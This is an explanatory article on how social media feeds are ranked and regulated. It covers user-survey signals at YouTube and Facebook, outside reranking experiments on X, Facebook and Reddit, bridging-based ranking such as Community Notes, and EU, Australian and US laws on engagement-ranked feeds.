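YouTube wouldn't tell Fortune (2019) whether it had abandoned watch time as a measure of success. Search Engine Journal reported 2025 statements by YouTube's Todd Beaupré suggesting that the company kept using clicks and watch time after it added surveys.

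### From a few answers to a prediction for every post

A platform first asks a small random sample of users about a particular post. Its engineers then train a model to predict the answer from what the platform knows about the user and the post. Finally, they run the model on every candidate post in every feed. They multiply the predicted answer, such as the probability that the user would call the post worth their time, by its own weight and add the result to the post's ranking score. To check the model, YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and compares them with the predictions.

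Most likes and comments come from a small fraction of users, whereas a platform that surveys users at random is as likely to ask someone who never comments as someone who comments all day. But people can ignore the question, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. On the film recommendation site MovieLens, most requests for a rating went unanswered, according to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026). A platform also normally asks about posts it has already shown. If it chose them by predicted engagement, the model learns little about posts ranked too low to be shown.

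The predictions are also weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, a model with that correlation would correctly pick which of two posts a user would rate higher 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

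It would be more useful when choosing from a large pool. If a feed showed the ten posts with the best predictions out of 500, users' ratings of those ten would average about half a standard deviation above the ratings of the whole pool. This assumes that the correlation holds among the posts with the highest predictions, which it may not. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects than for others, for example better for cats than for politics. A company that wants to use survey predictions for political posts may therefore need to survey many more people about them.

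The models also often use engagement data to predict survey answers. If people who like a post usually also say it was worth their time, the model will learn to favour posts likely to get likes, and the survey will add little beyond extra weight on likes. Surveys are most useful where answers and actions disagree, as when people finish a video and regret it, but the model needs enough answers about such cases to recognise them.

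Researchers are still working on this problem. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) tries to train one ranking function on both scarce questionnaire answers and plentiful records of clicks, watching and skips. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) compares how short videos rank by predicted actions with how they rank by questionnaire answers, and treats the difference as bias in the predicted actions. Both papers take questionnaire answers as the best available measure of true satisfaction, but showing that a ranking agrees better with those answers doesn't establish that they are right.

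*You Know What You Will Like* offers some evidence on how useful people's answers are. MovieLens members guessed how they would rate a particular film. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's machine signals combined, and adding it to those signals reduced the forecasting error by a quarter. The machine signals were at a disadvantage, because most of the rated films came from the hundred that the recommender had already ranked highest for that member, but the result still supports asking people.

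*You Know What You Will Like* is less encouraging for a platform that wants to ask a few questions and predict the rest. Summaries of a member's earlier guesses couldn't replace a guess about each film, so the paper recommends asking people about the items they are deciding on. Though practical for a two-hour film, this is hardly practical for a post that takes three seconds to read.

### "Worth your time" at Facebook

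Facebook was using surveys against viral hoaxes by 2015. According to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), the company asked people whether they would rather see a viral post or other posts, and ranked the viral post lower if enough of them preferred the others. If people chose the viral post, its ranking stayed the same.

In 2019, Facebook began asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" It announced the question in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), along with surveys about which friends people most wanted to hear from. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) argues that surveys give a more complete picture than engagement because people mostly answer them outside the moment of reacting to a post. She also announced tests of new questions, such as whether a post was inspirational and which topics people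 wanted to see less of. Meta says in its public explanation of ranking that predictions based on the "worth your time" survey are among those it combines into a post's score.

Facebook also applied the question to civic content. Cameron and colleagues list an internal launch note called "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", about an experiment to rank the civic posts most worth a user's time higher. The title suggests that Facebook was predicting the answers from engagement data. In a 15-day test in 2020, possibly the same experiment, adding predicted answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12 per cent, according to a leaked document cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

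That is a useful result for a survey question that doesn't mention truth. The reduction is far smaller than Meta's misinformation classifiers could achieve, but using the survey doesn't require anyone at the company to decide which posts are false. The test was too short to show whether people would use Facebook less or whether publishers would find a way round the new signal.

In 2022, Facebook tested a different kind of explicit feedback, the X in the corner of a post that people click to hide it. These clicks were rare, at about one for every 200 positive reactions, but Facebook trained a model on them to predict which posts a user would dislike. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. Facebook used the survey to judge a change made with other data, which avoids the circularity of the Twitter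 audit, where the same answers were used both to choose the tweets and to measure the result.

Ranking changes had much less effect on people's answers to survey questions about Facebook as a whole. When the company compared its 2018 MSI ranking with a holdout group, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 per cent higher with MSI. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. These results are some evidence against blaming MSI for that summer's complaints about feed quality, but the measures were crude. An internal document described them as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

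### Short-term losses and long-term use

Cunningham and colleagues made most of these internal results easier to find by collecting them in their 2024 review. They had drafted 20 propositions about ranking and discussed them at an eight-hour workshop. One of the team told Tech Policy Press that they were in some sense "just documenting conventional wisdom", though of a kind few outsiders knew.

The participants believed that a platform could bring people back more often if it ranked posts partly by quality, meaning a score that is the same for every viewer. Approval from a diverse group of users was one promising sign of quality, and it is the basis of bridging-based ranking.

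They were less hopeful about settings, because on most platforms only a few per cent of users at most change how their feed is ranked. Meta found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Settings therefore give a platform the explicit preferences of only a small and unusual group.

Demoting low-quality content can reduce engagement at first but increase it later, so the measured effect depends on how long a company waits. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015, watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Goodrow's 2021 post mentions only the later gain, which it also puts at 0.5 per cent. A launch test of the usual one or two weeks would probably have shown a loss, and the team might have dropped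 the change. Facebook's clickbait demotions showed a similar reversal over two years.

Two cases can't establish a general rule, and both concern demotions of low-quality content, not surveys. The review's abstract lists surveys among the signals that can increase retention, but the evidence in the body is weaker. Several platforms report only that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention, and that others did not. "We do not know of any clear public evidence on this point," Cunningham and colleagues write. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using such surveys anyway, which suggests that they found them useful, though perhaps for pleasing advertisers or regulators rather than for retention.

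### Why YouTube overrules satisfied viewers

A survey answer is also a proxy, and it depends on the question asked. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also had trouble getting people to give ratings below four on a five-point scale. If YouTube's viewers are equally generous, its four-star threshold will count most watch time as valued. In one survey, YouTube tried to spread out the answers by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

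A company can also choose the question that produces the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a platform could test wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. According to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That may have made the question useful for reducing misinformation, but choosing questions this way is a poor method of finding out what users want.

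Even when a survey question is well chosen and the answer sincere, it reflects only the respondent's own view. Goodrow points out that someone may be "very satisfied" by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube still doesn't want to recommend. In 2019, the company began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Trained evaluators assess a sample of videos using published guidelines, with help from doctors on medical claims, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. The method resembles a satisfaction survey, except that the answers come from evaluators instead of ordinary viewers, and the evaluators' answers take precedence when the two conflict. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction was the most important thing for the system "after responsibility".

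YouTube says this reduced American viewing of borderline videos by 70 per cent, but the figure covers only viewing that came from recommendations of channels people don't subscribe to. If such recommendations had supplied half of all borderline viewing, and the other half had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by 35 per cent.

Goodrow also disputes the idea that borderline videos are unusually engaging, which Zuckerberg had said of similar posts on Facebook. He notes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-earth videos. This is weak evidence, because views depend on how often YouTube recommends a video, and YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years. Zuckerberg's claim was about how people respond to a post once they see it. Both men do, however, report that people say in surveys that they don't like this material.

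## Reranking experiments run from outside the platforms

YouTube and Facebook can test new ranking signals on their own users. Outside researchers used to need a company's help, as in the 2020 trials with Meta, or had to compare feeds that a platform already offered. In 2024, two teams used browser extensions to rerank volunteers' feeds without involving the platforms. Both found that a different ranking could slightly reduce hostility between supporters of the two main American parties.

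### How an extension reorders a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers. The researchers' browser extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends it to their server, where a model scores each post, for example by how hostile it is. The server reorders the posts and returns them to the page, which looks the same as usual. According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, an extension can also edit a post's text or the counts shown with it.

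X's own ranking still chooses the batch of posts, so researchers can only rearrange those posts unless they add others from elsewhere. Scoring the posts also takes time, and a slow feed could itself change how people behave, so both teams gave their control groups the same delay. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method overcame a challenge that had "seemed insurmountable".

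### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts make people colder towards the other party. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

The researchers' software first picked out political posts. A large language model then checked each one for eight attitudes that an earlier study had treated as threats to democracy:

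- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from opponents
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these, so one that showed only dislike of the other party kept its place in the feed.

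The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5 per cent political posts. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds were unaltered for the first three. The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts from the participant's own political side, taken from other participants' feeds.

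| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| The same question, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

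All the effects on feelings are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects are less likely to be due to chance because two separate groups moved in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts with about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

The two shifts are about the same size, although the cut in exposure was about four times as large as the increase. Hostile posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw before the intervention, so a cut of 91 per cent would leave about 1 per cent, while a rise of 23 per cent would bring them to about 13 per cent. Hostile posts from a user's own side may have more effect than the average hostile post, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

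The chronological feed in the Meta trial had no detectable effect on polarisation, perhaps partly because the usual Facebook feed contained little uncivil content to begin with. Piccardi and colleagues seem to have removed much more hostility, although the definitions differ.

The evidence on engagement is less settled. In the 2024 version of the paper, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, against 0.74 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in time spent. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Showing fewer hostile posts therefore seems likely to reduce engagement slightly.

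Hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts, though political posts got more than non-political ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 Twitter audit, in which ranking favoured angrier political tweets. Twitter's heavy weighting of replies may explain the difference, if hostile posts get more replies but not more likes.

### How bridging-based ranking works

Piccardi and colleagues looked for posts to demote. Bridging-based ranking instead looks for posts to promote, namely those that win approval from people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives a simple formula. It divides people into groups, finds the share of each group that approves of an item, and takes the lowest share as the item's score:

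score = min(approval in group 1, approval in group 2, …)

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if people with differing viewpoints find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the model that X fits to the ratings:

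predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal after accounting for viewpoint, and X uses it to score the note. X doesn't ask raters for their party. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the model learns viewpoints and scores together from the votes.

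Suppose that 80 raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 on the right have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally generous, so iᵤ is 0, and μ is 0.5. If 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right find note A helpful, the model has to satisfy two equations:

- left: 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.9
- right: 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.1

Adding them gives iₙ = 0, and subtracting them gives fₙ = −0.4. In the model, the note's success on the left is therefore due entirely to its slant. The table also includes two other notes.

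| Note | Left approval | Right approval | Approval among all 100 | Slant (fₙ) | Appeal across sides (iₙ) | Lowest group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.40 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.10 | 60% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 80% | −0.25 | 0.15 | 40% |

A majority vote would put B last, because the left has four times as many raters. Both bridging methods put A last, but the lowest-approval rule puts B first and the Community Notes model puts C first. C wins there even though most raters on the right reject it, because a strong result on one side can make up for a moderate one on the other. X's real scores would differ, since its algorithm also has to estimate each rater's viewpoint from a limited number of votes.

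X describes each viewpoint with a single number "to avoid overfitting", though it expects to use more as it collects more data. One number can capture only one main division. If religion and class both divided a country's raters, the model could treat a note as bridging because it appealed to raters of both religions, even if it appealed to only one class.

*Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, tested it with a survey. People with different political affiliations were more likely to find its chosen notes helpful than notes chosen by a method without bridging. This is good evidence that the algorithm works for short factual notes, but weaker evidence that it would work for a feed, which also contains jokes, family photos and arguments about values.

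### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* began in January 2024 as a contest with $60,000 in prize money for better ranking algorithms. The organisers received 21 entries and chose eight finalists, according to the challenge's newsletter. They tested three of the entries and two rankers of their own, which Google's Jigsaw unit helped to fund. A browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025.

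| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
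| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. Taken together, the rankers narrowed the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compares this with the two-degree shift in the experiment on X, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees came from participants becoming less warm towards their own.

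The polarisation result is also open to doubt because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still pass the 5 per cent threshold about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). But the researchers had registered in advance that they would pool the rankers, and the result fits the earlier experiment. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy between the parties or support for partisan violence. News knowledge didn't improve either, even with Add News, which was designed to increase it.

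Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best available compromise between its business and the public good. The rise on X suggests that some changes would cost a company little. But some participants may have moved time from Facebook to X, or from X's phone app to its website, and neither shift would necessarily benefit a company that applied the change to everyone.

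Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked about meaningful connections, useful information, and things that affected participants badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both put posts in people's feeds from accounts they didn't follow, sometimes replacing posts from accounts they followed.

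### What bridging promotes and suppresses

"Bridging" had two meanings among the five rankers. Uprank Bridging assessed a post's wording, while Diverse Approval was based on predictions of who would like the post. Only Diverse Approval resembles Community Notes. Instead of votes, it used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how the average Republican and the average Democrat would rate each post from 1 to 5, and a post needed at least 3 from both. The team did not systematically check these estimates. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarisation and was the only ranker that significantly reduced time on X.

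So far, there is little evidence that ranking a feed by approval across parties reduces hostility, and this trial provides no evidence about ranking by real votes. The evidence for ranking by tone is somewhat better. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) found that ranking news comments this way increased perceived respect, trustworthiness and interest. In the Challenge, the version that only promoted constructive wording had no significant effect, while the version that also demoted hostile wording did. However, the difference between the two versions was too small to be reliable.

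Bridging by approval disadvantages posts that only one side values, whether or not they are true. A report of police violence could get the same votes as note A, and both bridging methods would put it last. A comforting falsehood that both sides like would do well. Community Notes reduces this risk by asking whether a note is helpful, which is closer to asking about accuracy than Diverse Approval's standard of "valuable, interesting, and engaging".

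### Who decides what is harmful

Someone has to choose which qualities a model rewards or penalises. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier research, and they found no sign that the effects differed between Democrats and Republicans. Their model labelled posts about as consistently as trained people do, but consistent labelling doesn't show whether the anger in a post is justified. An accurate warning that a candidate plans to ignore an election result might still express animosity, distrust and opposition to cooperation.

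Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News that the team "didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship. Participants could still find the demoted posts if they scrolled far enough. But their exposure to those posts fell by 91 per cent, so few can have done so, and for most the effect was close to removal.

The Challenge involved more judgements. Challenging Stereotypes, for instance, rejected candidate posts that GPT-4o rated as too partisan, pessimistic, conspiratorial or frivolous. Team members set the cut-offs after labelling posts by hand. These choices may be sensible in an experiment, but a platform that made them for millions of people would face the accusations of bias that Facebook feared when it debated the angry reaction.

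Another option is to let users decide. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that grew partly out of the Challenge and lets people inspect and change its ranking. *Bouncer* (Philipose, 2026) describes a commercial filter for X that removes whatever users say they don't want, such as "arrogance" or "pessimism". These tools address the objection to central control, but they may not reduce hostility much. Few people change their feed settings, and participants in the Twitter audit mostly wanted to keep posts that attacked their opponents.

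A related objection is that political conflict can be good for democracy. The Challenge's researchers accept this and aim "to transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms". Their main measure doesn't distinguish between them, because it counts any cooling towards the other party as polarisation, even if that party has done something to deserve it. The researchers also acknowledge that some scholars see little connection between feelings towards the other party and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour. In their trial, polarisation fell a little and support for violence did not detectably change.

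### Short trials, desktop computers and authors

Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after a week of altered feeds, when the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant. One expert told Makin, writing in *Scientific American*, that the effects might fade or build up over time. The Challenge ran for much longer and still found a small effect at the end. Its researchers cite a review that found an average gain of 5.4 degrees from other ways to reduce polarisation, mostly single sessions. Reranking achieved much less, but a platform could apply it to everyone and keep it running.

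Keeping volunteers for months was difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which supports comparing the groups, though those who stayed may still not be typical of social media users.

Neither extension worked in phone apps, where most people use social media. The Challenge recruited people who did at least 30 per cent of their social media browsing on a desktop computer, so some may have seen the platform's usual ranking more than half of the time. This probably made the measured effects smaller than those a platform would get by changing its ranking everywhere.

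Like the Meta trials, these experiments were too small to give users a reason to change what they post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread and adjust what they post, which gradually changes what everyone can see. The Challenge's researchers expect this effect to work in their favour, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively if a platform rewarded it.

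The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but they dropped that classifier when they found that it mostly responded to comment length. On a real platform, people could have gained reach by writing longer comments. If a model rewarded a constructive tone, people could similarly learn to phrase the same attacks more politely. Real votes from both sides would be harder to win this way, though an organised group could still pretend to disagree with its allies on most posts and then vote with them on the one that mattered.

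## Laws on feeds ranked by engagement

Few laws regulate how much a comment or a share may count in a feed's ranking. The European Union instead gives users a choice of feed. Australia will make platforms ask users which feed they want as their default, and New York and California have restricted personalised feeds for minors. In 2026, European regulators and American juries also began to treat a platform's design as a harm for which its owner can be liable.

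### The European option without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, has two rules on what it calls recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms, other than small ones, to state the "main parameters" of their ranking in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others. The article doesn't require numerical weights, such as those X has published, so a company can say only that predicted comments matter a great deal.

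Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their interests or behaviour. The first platforms on the Commission's list had to comply from August 2023.

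The rule therefore restricts the data used to make a prediction, but not what the feed is designed to maximise. Suppose that 4 per cent of all users comment on or share a rumour about a local election, and 2 per cent do so with an article about the Milky Way. Juan has a 1 per cent chance of responding to the rumour and a 3 per cent chance of responding to the article. A feed that profiles him puts the article first. A feed that ranks posts by their average response puts the rumour first for everyone, including Juan, without profiling anyone. The platform would still be maximising comments and shares, though less accurately, and a user who rarely comments or shares might see more of what other people argue about.

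Meta's alternative on Facebook and Instagram was a chronological feed. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because the apps returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the chronological one. On 2 October 2025, four weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group. It held that a choice that doesn't last undermines the autonomy the Act is meant to give users. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve Dutch users' choices, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it failed to comply. Meta said it would appeal.

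The ruling makes the option more useful to people who want it, but doesn't help those who never look for it. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* said platforms had weakened the European rule by making the option hard to find. Even if the option were easy to find, few people might use it, because few change their feed settings.

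### Australia's choice of default

Australia's Prime Minister announced in *My Feed, My Way* (8 September 2026) that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow. Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) reports that the choice is for people over 16 because Australia already bars younger children from having accounts on several platforms.

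Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. The Senate approved it by 36 votes to 23 after the government made a deal with the Greens, and the House of Representatives approved it by 97 to 43 (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The deal raised the maximum penalty from a fixed A$109.2 million to the greater of that amount and 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above A$2.184 billion.

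None of this has changed anyone's feed yet, because the duty takes effect after 12 months and the choice of feed depends on further rules. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gave the minister power to require "user empowerment tools" from particular services, such as control over the kind of content a service recommends, but didn't write the choice into the duty. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) describes a consultation on the rules that will decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work.

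The plan doesn't require platforms to start anyone on the feed of followed accounts, so some reports overstated it by calling it a move to chronological defaults. The Indian Express' *Australia may let users switch off algorithmic feeds* places the plan between an opt-out, in which recommendations run until the user turns them off, and an opt-in, in which they stay off until the user turns them on. Most of the experts in the Straits Times article would have preferred recommendations to be off by default, but thought the companies would have reacted fiercely.

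Second, a feed of followed accounts need not be in date order. GeekRadar points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but leaves open how the service sorts them. Unless the minister's rules forbid it, Facebook could take every post from Juan's friends and Pages and rank them by predicted comments and shares, much as it did in 2018. Posts from strangers would appear only if a friend reshared them. The European parties and BuzzFeed would have had the same incentive as before among their own followers.

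In Australia, a user's choice of feed should last, so someone who picks the accounts they follow would see that feed at every visit. Bits of Freedom had to go to court to get this. It is hard to guess how many Australians will choose that feed. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, expects inertia to keep many people on the feed they already have. But more people may switch if a pop-up asks them than if they have to find a setting in a menu. The result will also depend on the pop-up's wording and on which feed people get if they close it without answering.

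The trials on Facebook and X suggest that people who moved to chronological feeds would spend less time on the platforms and see less uncivil content. They might also see more content from untrustworthy sources, and their polarisation would change little or not at all. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, asks whether the drop in use would be bad for anyone but the platforms.

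### A written assessment before a change of weights

The risk assessments required by the Australian draft could matter more for engagement ranking than the choice of feed. Each provider had to assess the foreseeable risks of its service in writing at least once a year, and before any change that could introduce new ones. It had to identify the design features behind each risk, record how well it expected its remedies to work, and give the assessment to the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, within 30 days of a request. The Digital Services Act places a similar duty on very large platforms and names recommender systems among the things they must examine.

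Under a rule like this, Facebook would probably have had to assess the points it gave comments and shares in 2018 before launching them. The regulator could then have asked for the assessment, instead of the public learning about the points from a leak three years later. The assessment might not have been any good, though, since Facebook's own tests before the launch couldn't show how publishers and political parties would adapt. The provider also has to do only what is "reasonably practicable", which in the draft meant weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it. A company could assess the risk, take some measures to reduce it, and keep ranking by comments and shares.

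The draft was much stricter about children under 16. It prohibited certain social media design features for them, including recommendations, endless feeds and counts of how many people have viewed or engaged with a child's posts. It defined a recommender feature very broadly, as any feature that selects material using information associated with the user's account. That information includes the list of accounts a user follows, so read literally, the definition would cover even a chronological feed of friends' posts. Parliament amended the bill after September, and the eSafety Commissioner can issue guidelines, so the rule may be narrower in practice.

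It may also be hard to enforce. The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* cites data from the parental control software maker Qustodio showing that Australian under-16s were using apps such as Instagram and TikTok more in August, despite the ban on accounts.

### Feeds for minors in New York and California

The two American laws change the default, but only for people under 18. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, bar platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that recommend, select or prioritise posts using information associated with the user or their device. Both laws exempt posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow.

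Like the EU's option, these laws regulate the data that a ranking uses. A platform can't sort a 15-year-old's feed by predictions of what that 15-year-old will comment on. The wording of the definition apparently still allows it to sort posts from followed accounts by the comments and shares they have received from everyone, because those totals aren't information about the minor. Platforms could keep using the formula behind MSI in that form, although engagement ranking is valuable to them mostly because it predicts individual behaviour.

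New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises its rules, which she proposed in September 2025. The rules must specify how platforms should determine a user's age. California's law at first covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors, but from January 2027 companies must take steps to find out whether a user is a minor.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit declined to block the law's restriction on using a minor's own engagement to rank posts in their feed, but it blocked a provision that would have hidden the number of likes on posts from minors by default.

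### Liability for addictive design

The European Commission and American plaintiffs have challenged features that keep people in an app. On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children. TikTok rejected the finding, which is not a ruling. The company can reply or offer changes, but a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

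This approach comes closest to regulating the ranking objective itself. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to adapt its recommender system, introduce effective breaks and gradually disable infinite scrolling. If the Commission insists on changes to the recommender, TikTok may have to stop optimising so heavily for watching and returning. But the complaint is about compulsive use, so it puts more pressure on TikTok to change how it uses time spent as a signal than how it uses comments and shares. A platform could show fewer videos per session and still choose the ones most likely to start an argument.

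The first American jury verdict of this kind came on 25 March 2026 in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal, and Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

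A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case had less to do with ranking because it was mainly about Meta's public statements on children's safety on its platforms.

The Los Angeles case depended on a distinction between design and content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors therefore had to leave aside the content K.G.M. had seen and consider how the companies had built and run their products. That distinction is harder to apply to ranking than to infinite scrolling, because any harm from ranking comes through the posts it selects.

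A verdict also gives engineers little guidance because it doesn't specify which features were negligent or to what degree. A company might respond by adding warnings, age checks and time limits without changing its ranking weights. Meta's $4.2 million share of the award is less than its average revenue for 15 minutes in 2024. The pressure comes from the other claims, which number well over a thousand. Australian companies and their foreign competitors may face similar pressure because the new law there includes a private right of action, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*.

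### The free-speech objection

Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the Digital Duty of Care "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to suppress lawful speech.

Their objection has some merit when applied to the duty to protect people from harmful material. The September draft let the minister add new categories of "seriously harmful" material by instrument, after taking the eSafety Commissioner's advice, and a company facing a fine of 5 per cent of its turnover has good reason to remove too much. The objection has much less merit when applied to the choice of feed, which removes no posts and lets the user decide. The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules* quotes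 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's answer: "It's not about giving government control. It's about giving people control."

In the United States, these laws face constitutional objections based on the rights of platforms as well as users. The Supreme Court wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. But the court expressly left open the status of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". The Ninth Circuit relied on this open question in the California case, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works, which a trade association couldn't establish for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits that November.

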